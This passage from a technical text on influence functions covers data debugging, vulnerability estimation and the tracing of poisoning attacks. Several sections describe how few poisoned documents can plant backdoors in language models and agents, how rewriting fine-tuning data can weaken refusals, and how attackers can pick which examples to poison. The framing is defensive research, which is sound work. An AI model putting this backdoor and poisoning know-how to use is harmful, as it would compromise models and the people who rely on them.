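Influence scores may also reflect only loss or length. An example with a high loss tends to have a large gradient, and so does a long text if the loss is summed over its words. If the loss is averaged, very short texts can have the largest gradients. The analyst can rank the training data by loss and by length and compare both rankings with the influence ranking. If either matches it closely, the compute-intensive influence calculation has added little. In the bad-advice experiments, neither loss nor length reliably identified the examples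 that caused the misalignment, so an influence ranking that followed either one would have been misleading.

Comparing two kinds of estimator is a further safeguard. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that one kind alone may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Choosing the estimator and its settings before looking at any rankings makes this kind of selective choice harder.

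## From influential examples to corrected data and better features

Once an influence ranking has picked out training examples to inspect, a person still has to work out what is wrong with them, if anything, and what to change. The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick the predictions to explain. Most will be errors, but some should be correct answers that look suspicious.
2. List the most helpful and most harmful training examples for each prediction.
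3. Write down what the listed examples share, such as a label, a source, a word or a background.
4. Locate the input feature responsible.
5. Edit that feature in some held-out inputs and see whether the predictions change.
6. Change the data or the feature, retrain, and compare the two models.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for text classifiers in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). The fifth step guards against coincidence, since the listed examples may share a word that the model ignores. In one of their tests, the influential examples for a question-answering model often had the form "Is X the same as Y?". They changed "the same as" to "different from", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23 per cent changed. The model was evidently relying on the form of the question even when the meaning changed.

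### Choosing errors and reading the examples

One error can have an odd cause of its own, so a defender learns more from a group of errors with the same cause. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, find such groups by comparing influences. Each test input has a list of influence scores, one per training example, and two errors with similar lists probably have a common origin in the data. These lists are as long as the training set, so Wang and colleagues replace each one with a short vector. They approximate the inverse Hessian as $M D^{-1} M^\top$, where $M$ has relatively few columns and $D$ is diagonal, and compute

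$$\mu(z) = D^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

for each input $z$. The dot product of a training example's vector and a test input's vector is the estimated influence, apart from the sign convention. Inputs with nearby vectors therefore have similar influence lists, and a standard clustering algorithm can group them. The defender can also set a rule, such as at least 50 inputs with accuracy below 60 per cent, and keep splitting the clusters until some satisfy it.

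One small study suggests that a bare list of influential training examples is a poor tool for finding a bad feature. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted false cues in film reviews, for instance by inserting certain neutral adjectives into the positive ones, and asked nine graduate students to work out the cues from reviews that the model had misclassified. Students who saw only the influential training reviews identified 3.7 per cent of the cues, and most gave up early. The figure was 31.6 per cent when the important words were highlighted in the misclassified review, and 47.0 per cent when they were highlighted in the influential training reviews.

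### Four children among 20,000 patients

Koh and Liang worked through most of the procedure on a fault they had created. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Each patient had 127 features, such as age group, length of stay and test results. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had. A model trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

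Reading the model's coefficients did not single out the feature that marks whether the patient is a child, because 14 other features had larger coefficients. A large coefficient can also be legitimate, and the list of coefficients has no connection to the errors that need explaining.

Koh and Liang picked one of the misclassified children at random and calculated how much each training patient influenced that child's prediction. The four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned strongly helped the prediction, while the other three strongly harmed it.

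The Hessian explains why so few patients can have so much influence. In logistic regression, a patient adds curvature to a feature's coefficient only if the feature is nonzero for that patient. For a yes-or-no feature, each patient adds at most 0.25/n, where n is the number of patients. Four children among 20,000 patients therefore add at most 4 × 0.25/20,000 = 0.00005 to the curvature of the child coefficient. The curvature for a feature that half the patients have can reach 0.125, which is 2,500 times as much. At these values, if we ignore correlations between features and any penalty on large coefficients, the inverse Hessian magnifies gradients along the child coefficient 2,500 times as much as along the common one.

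To find the feature responsible, Koh and Liang applied the altered-input formula to the four children. The child indicator contributed significantly to the size of the influence. Since an indicator can only be 0 or 1, a defender could confirm this by switching it off and applying the version of the formula for whole replacements.

The best repair would be to add more records of children. The three harmful records were accurate, so relabelling them would introduce errors, and deleting them would leave the model with one child to learn from. Dropping the indicator would make the model treat a child like an adult with the same test results. Koh and Liang diagnosed the fault but didn't report a repaired model. The fault was extreme, and a milder one would presumably stand out less.

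### Finding wrong labels without known errors

A defender may have no test errors to start from. In that case Koh and Liang rank training examples by self-influence, which is the influence of an example on the model's loss on that same example. Apart from its sign, it is

$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Self-influence divided by n predicts how much the loss on an example would rise if training left that example out. The rise is large when the model fits the label only because the example is in the data. For the earlier training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the self-influences are 9, 4, 1 and 36. Removing the 10 moves the estimate from 4 to 2 and raises the loss on the 10 from 18 to 32.

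Koh and Liang tested the ranking on 4,147 emails from the Enron spam collection, using a logistic regression on the words in each email. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random, which a careful attacker wouldn't do, and simulated a reviewer who works down a list of the emails and corrects every flipped label. Over 40 repeats, the reviewer repaired the data with fewer checks when the list was ordered by self-influence than when it was ordered by training loss or at random.

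*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) found that self-influence detects mislabelled examples well in both images and tables, but that none of the influence-based signals it compared could detect anomalous examples. Some of these signals add positive and negative scores together, so an example with strong effects in both directions can score near zero.

In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), a reviewer using ordinary influence functions on a subset of the CIFAR-10 photographs would have had to check 75 per cent of the training data to find about 80 per cent of the wrong labels, which is hardly better than checking at random. Some mislabelled images had smaller gradients than correctly labelled ones. With an alternative estimator that relies mainly on forward passes, the reviewer would have found over 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the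 first 300 images checked.

Starting from a known error doesn't always help either. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) lists the ten most harmful training images for a misclassified input. All ten had flipped labels in the handwritten digit test, but only three did in the chest X-ray test. Since 20 per cent of the training labels were flipped, ten randomly chosen images would include two flipped labels on average, and three or more about a third of the time. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, which a reviewer might still want to know about.

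### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two models can give the same answer but have learned it from very different examples. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception, a deep network pretrained on a large image collection, with only its last layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine that compares images by the distance between their pixel values. Both correctly classified the same photograph of a fish.

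For the support vector machine, influence fell to almost nothing as pixel distance from the test photograph grew. Fish that resembled the photograph were mostly helpful, and dogs that resembled it were mostly harmful. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images showed the distinctive markings of clownfish, and some of its other helpful images were dogs that looked nothing like the test photograph. An accuracy score would count the two models' answers as equally good, but the influence lists suggest that the support vector machine would be more likely to fail on a fish in an unfamiliar pose or setting, though Koh and Liang didn't test this.

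Sometimes a model gets the right answer from a cue that anyone can fake. Some IMDb film reviews include a rating such as "8/10" in the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether reviews were positive, then edited the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating changed 9 per cent of the predictions, while replacing it with the most misleading one (1 for a positive review, 10 for a negative one) changed 38 per cent. A rating never appeared among the top five words when they counted all the words in the influential training reviews, but it did for 98 per cent of test reviews when they counted only the most important word in each influential review.

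A cue can also cause errors by being absent, in which case inspecting the test input won't reveal it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of every training photograph of a sheep but none of a cow. The model then often classified sheep without the square as cows. A standard method for highlighting the important parts of an image marked the sheep itself. Bacha and George instead found the most influential training images and calculated which pixels in those images the influence score was most sensitive to, which highlighted the red square. They ranked the images by cosine similarity between gradients. Plain influence functions worked less well because unusual or high-loss images tended to rank highest for many different inputs.

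### Matching the repair to the fault

Hammoudeh and Lowd list several sources of anomalous training examples, including shifts in the population, measurement errors, labelling mistakes and poisoning. Examples from different sources can look alike in an influence ranking, so the defender has to read them and check where they came from before choosing a repair.

| What the influential examples show | Usual repair | How an adversary could use the fault |
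|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel, or remove if the right label is unclear | Submit more wrong labels of the same kind |
| Corrupt or irrelevant records | Remove, and fix the source | Send more through the same source |
| Accurate but scarce examples of a group | Collect more | Send inputs from that group, or add false records of it |
| A cue that predicts the label only in this data set | Redesign or drop the feature, or collect examples where the cue and label disagree | Add the cue to an input, or take it away |
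| Different cases that have the same features | Add a feature that separates them | Make a harmful input resemble the harmless case |

Reliance on easily changed cues is the easiest fault to exploit because the attacker only needs to control an input. An attacker can add "10/10" to a hostile review without changing what the review means to a human reader. A useful test of any feature is therefore how hard it would be for an attacker to change it without giving up their aim. A spammer can easily change the wording of an email, but can't remove the link to the shop without losing the sale.

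Attackers can also, without access to the training data, send inputs from a group that the data barely covers. The model has few examples of such inputs to learn from, so it makes more errors on them. For example, someone committing payment fraud might route transactions through a country that rarely appears in the training data.

An attacker who can add training data also needs fewer false records where real ones are scarce. Of the 24 children in the original hospital data, 3 had returned. An attacker would have to add 19 false records of returning children to make returning the more common outcome. In a group of four children of whom one had returned, three false records would be enough. The same applies to any region of the input space where a handful of examples determine the answer, even if those examples don't belong to a named group.

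Dropping a feature works only if no other feature can stand in for it. A model without the child indicator might still identify children by their weight or medication. The defender therefore has to retrain the model and repeat the edited-input test to check that the fault has gone. The comparison between the old and new models should cover new errors as well as the original ones, because the repair was chosen to fix the original ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that summed influence scores generally understate the joint effect of related examples, so these scores can't replace retraining.

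### Malware and intrusion detection

Little published evidence shows that influence results have changed the features of a working malware, spam or intrusion detector. The spam experiment corrected labels but did not change the features. The closest case is *Influence Sketching*, by Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) at the security company Cylance. It adapted Cook's distance to a malware classifier with 2.3 million training files and 98,450 features, using random projection to reduce the features to 5,000 dimensions. Scoring every file took about an hour and a half on one rented server.

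An automatic system had labelled the files by looking for known signs of malware, so it tended to miss new kinds. Wojnowicz and colleagues inspected the ten most influential files on which the classifier and the label disagreed. All ten were labelled "clean", but eight turned out to be suspicious or plainly harmful, including a video editor infected with a worm. The classifier was wrong about the other two, an installer for encryption software and a printer driver whose system calls resembled those of malware. Wojnowicz and colleagues suggest that new features might help separate such programs from malware, but don't report building any.

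They also show why a defender shouldn't just delete the highest-ranked files. Removing a random 10 per cent of the training files lowered accuracy from 99.47 to 99.45 per cent, while removing the most influential 10 per cent lowered it to 90.24 per cent. Part of that drop may be misleading, because the test labels came from the same fallible system. The ranking was more useful for directing human effort. Limiting the review to the most influential 1 per cent of files cut the apparent false alarms to inspect from 1,780 to 133.

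Other security research looks for bad features without measuring the influence of training examples. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examines malware classifiers trained on different mixtures of unpacked files and packed files, whose contents are compressed or disguised. When all the harmless files were unpacked and all the malware was packed, the most prominent feature was the string "QQSV", which was common in the harmless files and mostly missing from the malware. A malware author could probably add such a string with almost no effort. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also deals with attributing decisions to input features. Such work can identify a fragile feature, but a defender still has to find the training data that led the model to rely on it.

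### Counteracting a learned feature in a language model

A language model learns its own features during training, so its developers can't delete a bad one from a table. The nearest equivalent to a feature in a table is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Pushing the activations along such a direction makes a behaviour, such as refusing a request, more or less likely. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted behaviours in the data before training and counteract them during training. They too diagnose a problem and then repair it, though they don't estimate the influence of individual examples.

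Bhalla and colleagues study preference data, which pairs a chosen answer to each prompt with a rejected one. Training on this data makes a model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. To find out how chosen and rejected answers differ, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They group features that tend to occur together and measure which groups are more active in the chosen answers.

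They applied the method to Dolci, a common open data set, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to check the predictions. Predictions about the data set as a whole matched the actual changes closely, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. They also used the method to find that some of the chosen answers complied with unsafe requests. Training on Dolci made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones.

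The repair rests on a standard result. Suppose training maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and an unwanted trait adds 0.7 to the reward, training makes answers with the trait about twice as likely as before, relative to otherwise equal answers without it. Reward shaping removes this advantage by subtracting a score for the trait, $s$, so the reward $r$ becomes $r - \lambda s$. Activation steering pushes the activations towards the trait during training, so the parameters don't have to change to produce it, and stops when training ends. Inoculation prompting does the same with a temporary instruction that asks for the trait. A fourth option is to filter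 out the words or examples that carry the trait.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these methods on planted traits. They altered the data for 5 per cent of the prompts in each of two training stages to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The goblin data led the model to mention goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but filtering individual words was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. The researchers knew which traits they had planted and used separate examples to find each trait's direction, so the test measured how well the methods removed traits, not whether they could detect them.

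Restoring the safeguards that Dolci had weakened was harder. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers weakened the refusal direction, perhaps because the model learned to compensate for the steering. Bhalla and colleagues got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, where training on the data taught the model not to refuse.

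Behaviours are often linked, although the methods assume they are independent. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emojis. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in answers about physics. All four declined on average, but the change was statistically significant only for made-up links to sensitive resources. Filtering out examples of questionable fan fiction did not fully stop training from making the model more likely to write it. An earlier training stage had contained many more such examples, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that related examples left in the preference data amplified what the model already knew.

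## Estimating how easily a model can be changed through its training data

Before any attack, a defender may also want to know how far someone could move a model's decisions by tampering with a small part of the training data. Influence scores show how few examples support a decision and predict how much a small edit to each example would change that decision.

### When a few examples carry a decision

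Koh and Liang warn that a model is vulnerable when a small number of training points have a lot of influence on it. An attacker who controls five training examples can usually do little if thousands contribute about equally to a prediction, but can control the prediction if those five are the only ones that matter. Koh and Liang's hospital model was an extreme case, since four children in the training data largely determined its predictions for other children.

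One simple measure of concentration is the share of total absolute influence that comes from the top few examples. In the four-number example, with training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a test value of 2, the predicted effects of removing each value are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −3. Ignoring signs, these effects total 6, and the 10 accounts for half of that.

A more direct measure is the number of examples an attacker would have to tamper with. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Suppose a rule approves a request when the four-number model's estimate is above 3. Removing the 10 lowers the estimate from 4 to 2 and flips the decision from approval to rejection, so the smallest set contains only that example.

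For linear text classifiers with two classes, these sets were often small. Their size also gave some information about uncertainty that the predicted probability did not, so a prediction can have a high probability and still depend on a few examples. But the experiments did not test whether a small set makes a prediction fragile. A prediction may also have several small sets, in which case protecting one of them isn't enough.

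*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) counts how many training examples would have to be relabeled, rather than removed, to change a prediction. This is closer to what an attacker could do if they can submit wrong labels but can't delete anyone else's data. The number was related to the predicted probability and to the amount of label noise in the data.

The type of tampering matters a lot in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5 per cent of the data and retrained four models. Deleting the top-ranked examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses in those examples could make the models decline much more or much less often, and it had a larger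 effect than rewriting random examples.

They repeated the test on refusals of harmful requests, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they rewrote the examples ranked as most helpful to refusal, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random ones. Deleting the helpful examples lowered the score only to 0.83. On another safety test, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, so the ranking doesn't always give an attacker an advantage. Still, a defender who measures exposure only by deleting influential examples could badly underestimate what an attacker could do by editing them.

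### A vulnerability score for small edits

The altered-input formula gives the rate at which the test loss rises as each pixel of a training image changes. Call this rate $v_{ij}$ for pixel $j$ of training image $i$. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\eta$, the most damaging choice is to move each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. The predicted rise is then

$$\eta \sum_j |v_{ij}|.$$

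If an attacker controls $k$ images, the defender can add up the $k$ largest of these sums. Koh and Liang suggest that developers could use the size of the $v_{ij}$ values to measure how vulnerable their models are to attacks on the training set.

In the four-number example, the rate is 0.5 for every training value, so the predicted rise in loss when the 10 becomes 11 is 0.5, close to the actual rise of 0.53. If all four values increase by 1, the predicted rise is 2 but the actual rise is 2.5. The prediction is too low because the loss gets steeper as the estimate moves away from the test value.

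An attacker who can delete the 10 can flip the approval decision, while one who can only lower values by 1 has to lower all four, which brings the estimate to exactly 3. A defender should choose the measure that matches what an attacker could do to the data.

Loss is also a poor measure for confident predictions. If the test value were 4, the test gradient and every score would be zero, yet each unit of edit would still move the estimate by 1/4. Similarly, a classifier that is confidently right has a test gradient close to zero and so appears safe. A better measure is the margin, the gap between the model's output for the right class and its output for the class the attacker wants. Dividing the margin by the predicted change per unit of edit estimates how large an edit the attacker needs. In the approval example, the margin is 1 and each unit of edit moves the estimate by 1/4, so the attacker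 must lower a single value by 4. This calculation is exact for a mean but gives only a rough first guess for a neural network.

### The dog and fish attack

Koh and Liang used the formula in 2017 to attack their own classifier of dogs and fish. It was trained on 1,800 images and correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For each of the 591, they tried to flip the prediction by making imperceptible changes to a few training images and retraining. Changing one training image per test image flipped 57 per cent of the predictions, changing two flipped 77 per cent, and ten flipped all but one.

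They attacked each test image separately, with its own altered training set, so no single set caused hundreds of errors. But in a test with 30 photographs of Koh's dog, changing one training image flipped the model's predictions for 16 of them. Other researchers had used a mathematically equivalent method to attack a support vector machine in 2012, but they had to alter the images visibly.

Koh and Liang made three observations that are useful to a defender:

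- **The changes were much larger in feature space.** The pixels moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features that the network computes from the pixels, the change was about as large as that average distance. A defender could therefore look for altered images among the features, although Koh and Liang didn't test this.
- **The attack used directions in which the training data varied little.** Few other examples constrain the model there, so it overfits to the altered image. This suggests collecting more varied examples, or penalising large weights so that the model can't move as far in those directions.
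- **Ambiguous and mislabelled images were good places to attack.** The model has low confidence in them, which makes them highly influential. The image that flipped the 16 dog photographs showed both a dog and a fish. The model gave its label a probability of 77 per cent, while the next lowest in the training set was 90 per cent. A defender can find such images just by sorting the training data by confidence, and can then correct or remove them.

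The attack had favourable conditions. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression to fixed features. When the whole network is trained, the features change too and influence estimates are less accurate. The attacker also knew the model, the training data and the test image. The changes to the images were so small that saving them as ordinary 8-bit files would have rounded every pixel back to its original value.

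### Some predictions are easier to change than others

An average success rate can hide large differences between attack targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a network misclassify each of 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes. They let the attacker alter 1 per cent of the training data and tested each attack in eight training runs. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks succeeded in every run, while 17 per cent succeeded in less than 40 per cent of runs.

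Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict these differences without carrying out an attack. One way is to train the model on clean data many times from different random starting points and check its prediction for a given input after every pass through the data. They call the share of correct predictions the input's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). For CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 passes, which gave 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks on images with low EPA succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average. For images with high EPA, the rate was as low as 47 per cent for some target classes. A defender who doesn't know the correct label can instead measure how often the model gives its most common answer.

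Another measure needs only the finished model. It is the smallest single gradient step on the test input that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer $y_p$:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta>0 : f(x;\,\hat\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(x,y_p,\hat\theta)) = y_p\}.$$

A small $\delta$ means the parameters have to move only a short way in that direction. Unlike EPA, $\delta$ can distinguish between wrong classes, some of which are much easier to reach than others. However, it doesn't account for whether training data could produce such a step. The altered-input score does, but it relies on an inverse Hessian that is hard to estimate. A defender could use $\delta$ or EPA to find the most exposed inputs, then use influence to find the training examples that affect them. Neither measure is meant for backdoors, where the difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

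### Whether more training data helps

Koh and Liang expected attacks to get harder as the number of training examples grows. The altered-input formula supports this because it divides by n. If the four-number data set contained ten copies of each value, changing one of the 40 values by 1 would raise the test loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Backdoors in language models don't seem to follow this pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter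 model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate.

A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. More photographs of dogs and fish help to determine how a model should classify another photograph of a dog. But a trigger normally appears in no clean example, so clean data doesn't teach the model what to do with it. Suppose a least-squares model has a feature that is 1 in $k$ poisoned examples and 0 in the other examples. The attacker wants the output to be 1 when the feature is present, and the rest of the model contributes nothing. With a penalty of strength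 $\lambda$ on the squared weight, training chooses the weight $b$ that minimises

$$\frac{k}{2n}(b-1)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b=\frac{k}{k+\lambda n}.$$

Without the penalty, $b$ is 1 however much clean data there is, because the poisoned examples' gradient and the curvature along this weight both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so n cancels out. With ten poisoned examples and $\lambda = 0.001$, $b$ falls from 0.91 when n is 1,000 to 0.09 when n is 100,000. More clean data therefore protects this model only if there is a penalty. Language models are far more complicated, and Souly and colleagues say that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may also matter.

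If a trigger never appears in the clean data, the Hessian has no curvature along the trigger's weight, so the vulnerability score depends almost entirely on the damping the analyst chose. A low score on clean data is therefore no evidence that a model would resist a backdoor.

The number 250 applies to a simple behaviour and shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that cause hidden tool calls by an AI agent, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Clean data helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor from appearing without its trigger, so an attacker who used more poisoned than clean examples would make the backdoor easier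 to notice.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run.

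Much larger amounts of poison worked better. When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, one kind of trigger succeeded 13 per cent of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 per cent with 1.7 billion and 93 per cent with 4 billion. All three models had trained on the same amount of text. The backdoors survived later training on clean data that taught the models to follow instructions and use tools. Souly and colleagues had not tested this, but they did find that continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

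For backdoors, a defender should estimate both how many documents an attacker could get into the training data and what percentage of the data they would make up. A larger web crawl may even increase the risk, because it gives the attacker more pages on which to place the same number of documents.

### Attackers can use influence scores too

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to make small edits to 0.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images. With these edits, a network chose the attacker's class 37 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. The attack rarely changed a small language model's top prediction, transferred only weakly between types of network, and had less effect after longer retraining. Rosser and colleagues suggest that developers could defend against such attacks by penalising concentrated influence during training, but didn't test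 this.

An attacker can also gain a lot by choosing which examples to poison. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on the examples chosen. The method needs hundreds of training runs, and the paper tested it only on fine-tuning, not against active defences.

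A method that evaluated whole sets of examples found stronger sets than the influence-based methods did. With the same number of training runs, it reached an average success rate of 77 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best influence-based method. Adding up individual influence scores does not account for how examples reinforce or duplicate one another. In one experiment, giving the influence method more examples to choose from raised its scores but lowered the success rate from 36 to 16 per cent.

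Testing a model with randomly chosen poisoned examples can also understate how vulnerable it is. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' settings, random sets succeeded 4 per cent of the time on average, while the best set they found succeeded 78 per cent of the time. A test based on a few random sets would have made that model look almost immune to poisoning.

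## Tracing a poisoning attack to its examples and its target

A defender who suspects poisoning wants to know which training examples the attacker planted and which predictions the attacker wanted to change. Each answer helps find the other, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) look for both at once in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. An attacker who can add only a few examples can change the target's prediction only if those examples influence it strongly. An ordinary prediction gets weak support from many training examples and strong support from very few. A test input with unusually many strong supporters may therefore be an attack target, and those supporters are probably the poison.

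Finding the target also helps identify the attacker. If a spam filter has learned to discard every email from one retailer, a competitor may be responsible. A defender who knows who the attacker is can do more than repair the model, for instance by pursuing spammers through the companies that process their payments.

The defender doesn't have to know that a prediction is wrong, because Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate influence using the label the model chose. A high score means that a training example supports that label, whether or not it is correct. The defender does need the training data, some checkpoints from training and a list of test inputs worth checking.

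### Why well-learned poison gets a low score

Even when the target is known, ordinary estimators often fail to put the poison at the top of its influence ranking. An example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it. In a two-class model with the usual logistic loss, reducing an example's loss from 0.1 to 0.00001 makes its gradient about 9,500 times smaller, other things being equal. Gradient-based estimators therefore tend to rank well-fitted examples low, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. They prove that for a model with a single output and a loss of this kind, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to that output.

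Poisoned examples tend to have very low loss, because networks learn simple, consistent patterns such as a trigger quickly and confidently, and because learning one poisoned example helps the model fit similar ones. Each example's gradient is therefore close to zero, even though together the examples control the model's prediction on the target.

Hammoudeh and Lowd showed the problem with a deliberately unrealistic, easy test. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. A network trained on the photographs alone sorted handwritten digits into the two classes more or less at random, while one trained with the zeros included classified every new handwritten zero as an aeroplane. The planted zeros had clearly caused this, but influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential examples. During and after training, the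 typical loss on the planted zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than on many of the photographs.

### Dividing each gradient by its length

Dividing each gradient by its length before comparing it with others fixes this, because only its direction then counts. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0), a poisoned example has the gradient (0.01, 0) and a clean example has the gradient (2, 5). Their dot products with the test gradient are 0.01 and 2, so the clean example ranks far higher, even though the poison's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient and most of the clean example's does not. The clean gradient has a length of √29, or about 5.4, so after the division the clean example scores 0.37 and the poison scores 1.0.

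Hammoudeh and Lowd call this renormalisation and apply it to several estimators. Their main method is gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS, which is a renormalised version of TracInCP. TracInCP is the form of TracIn that scores every training example at every saved checkpoint. Leaving out a constant for the batch size, the GAS score of training example $i$ is

$$\sum_k \eta_k\, \frac{g_t^{(k)} \cdot g_i^{(k)}}{\lVert g_t^{(k)}\rVert\,\lVert g_i^{(k)}\rVert},$$

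where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $k$, and $g_t^{(k)}$ and $g_i^{(k)}$ are the gradients for the test input and the training example. Dividing by the length of the test gradient matters as well. That gradient is usually longest early in training, or when the model still disagrees with its final answer, and without the division a few such checkpoints could dominate the total.

The next table shows how well each method ranked the planted zeros, averaged over 30 networks. It uses AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) against recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flags). An AUPRC of 1 means every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. A random ranking would score about 0.015, the share of poison in the data.

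| Estimator | AUPRC with ordinary gradients | AUPRC after renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracInCP | 0.309 | 0.977 (GAS) |

With ordinary gradients, TracIn and TracInCP did better than the other two methods because they also use checkpoints from before the loss on the poison dropped sharply. The original TracIn counts only the training steps whose batch contained the example, so two identical examples can get very different scores depending on when they came up, a problem TracInCP avoids.

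After renormalisation, the score no longer predicts how much the loss would change if the example were absent. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that examples with large gradients do move the model more. To test whether the new rankings were still useful on ordinary data, they removed the top-ranked examples for selected test photographs and retrained. For every estimator and every share of data removed, the error rate on those photographs rose at least as much with the renormalised ranking as with the original.

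A further refinement, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one network tested, the first and last layers held 0.04 per cent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the target gradient's length. Without separate normalisation, those two layers could easily mask evidence of poisoning in the others.

### Finding an unknown target

The full procedure, FIT, has four steps:

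1. For each test input on the list, calculate the GAS score of every training example.
2. Convert each score into an anomaly score by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread.
3. For each test input, take the κth-largest anomaly score, and rank the test inputs by it.
4. For a test input near the top of the ranking, remove the training examples with the highest anomaly scores, retrain and recalculate. Repeat until the model changes its prediction for that input.

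The second step can't use the mean and standard deviation, because the poison itself would distort both. The measure of spread, called Q, tolerates as much bad data as the median does:

$$Q = 2.22 \times \{\,|v_i - v_j| : i < j\,\}_{(r)}, \qquad r = \binom{\lfloor n/2\rfloor + 1}{2}.$$

Q is 2.22 times the $r$th smallest distance between pairs of the $n$ scores, where $r$ is roughly a quarter of the number of pairs. The factor of 2.22 makes Q match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The more familiar median absolute deviation is equally robust, but it needs more data for the same accuracy. It also relies on the scores being symmetric, whereas an attack adds scores only on the high side.

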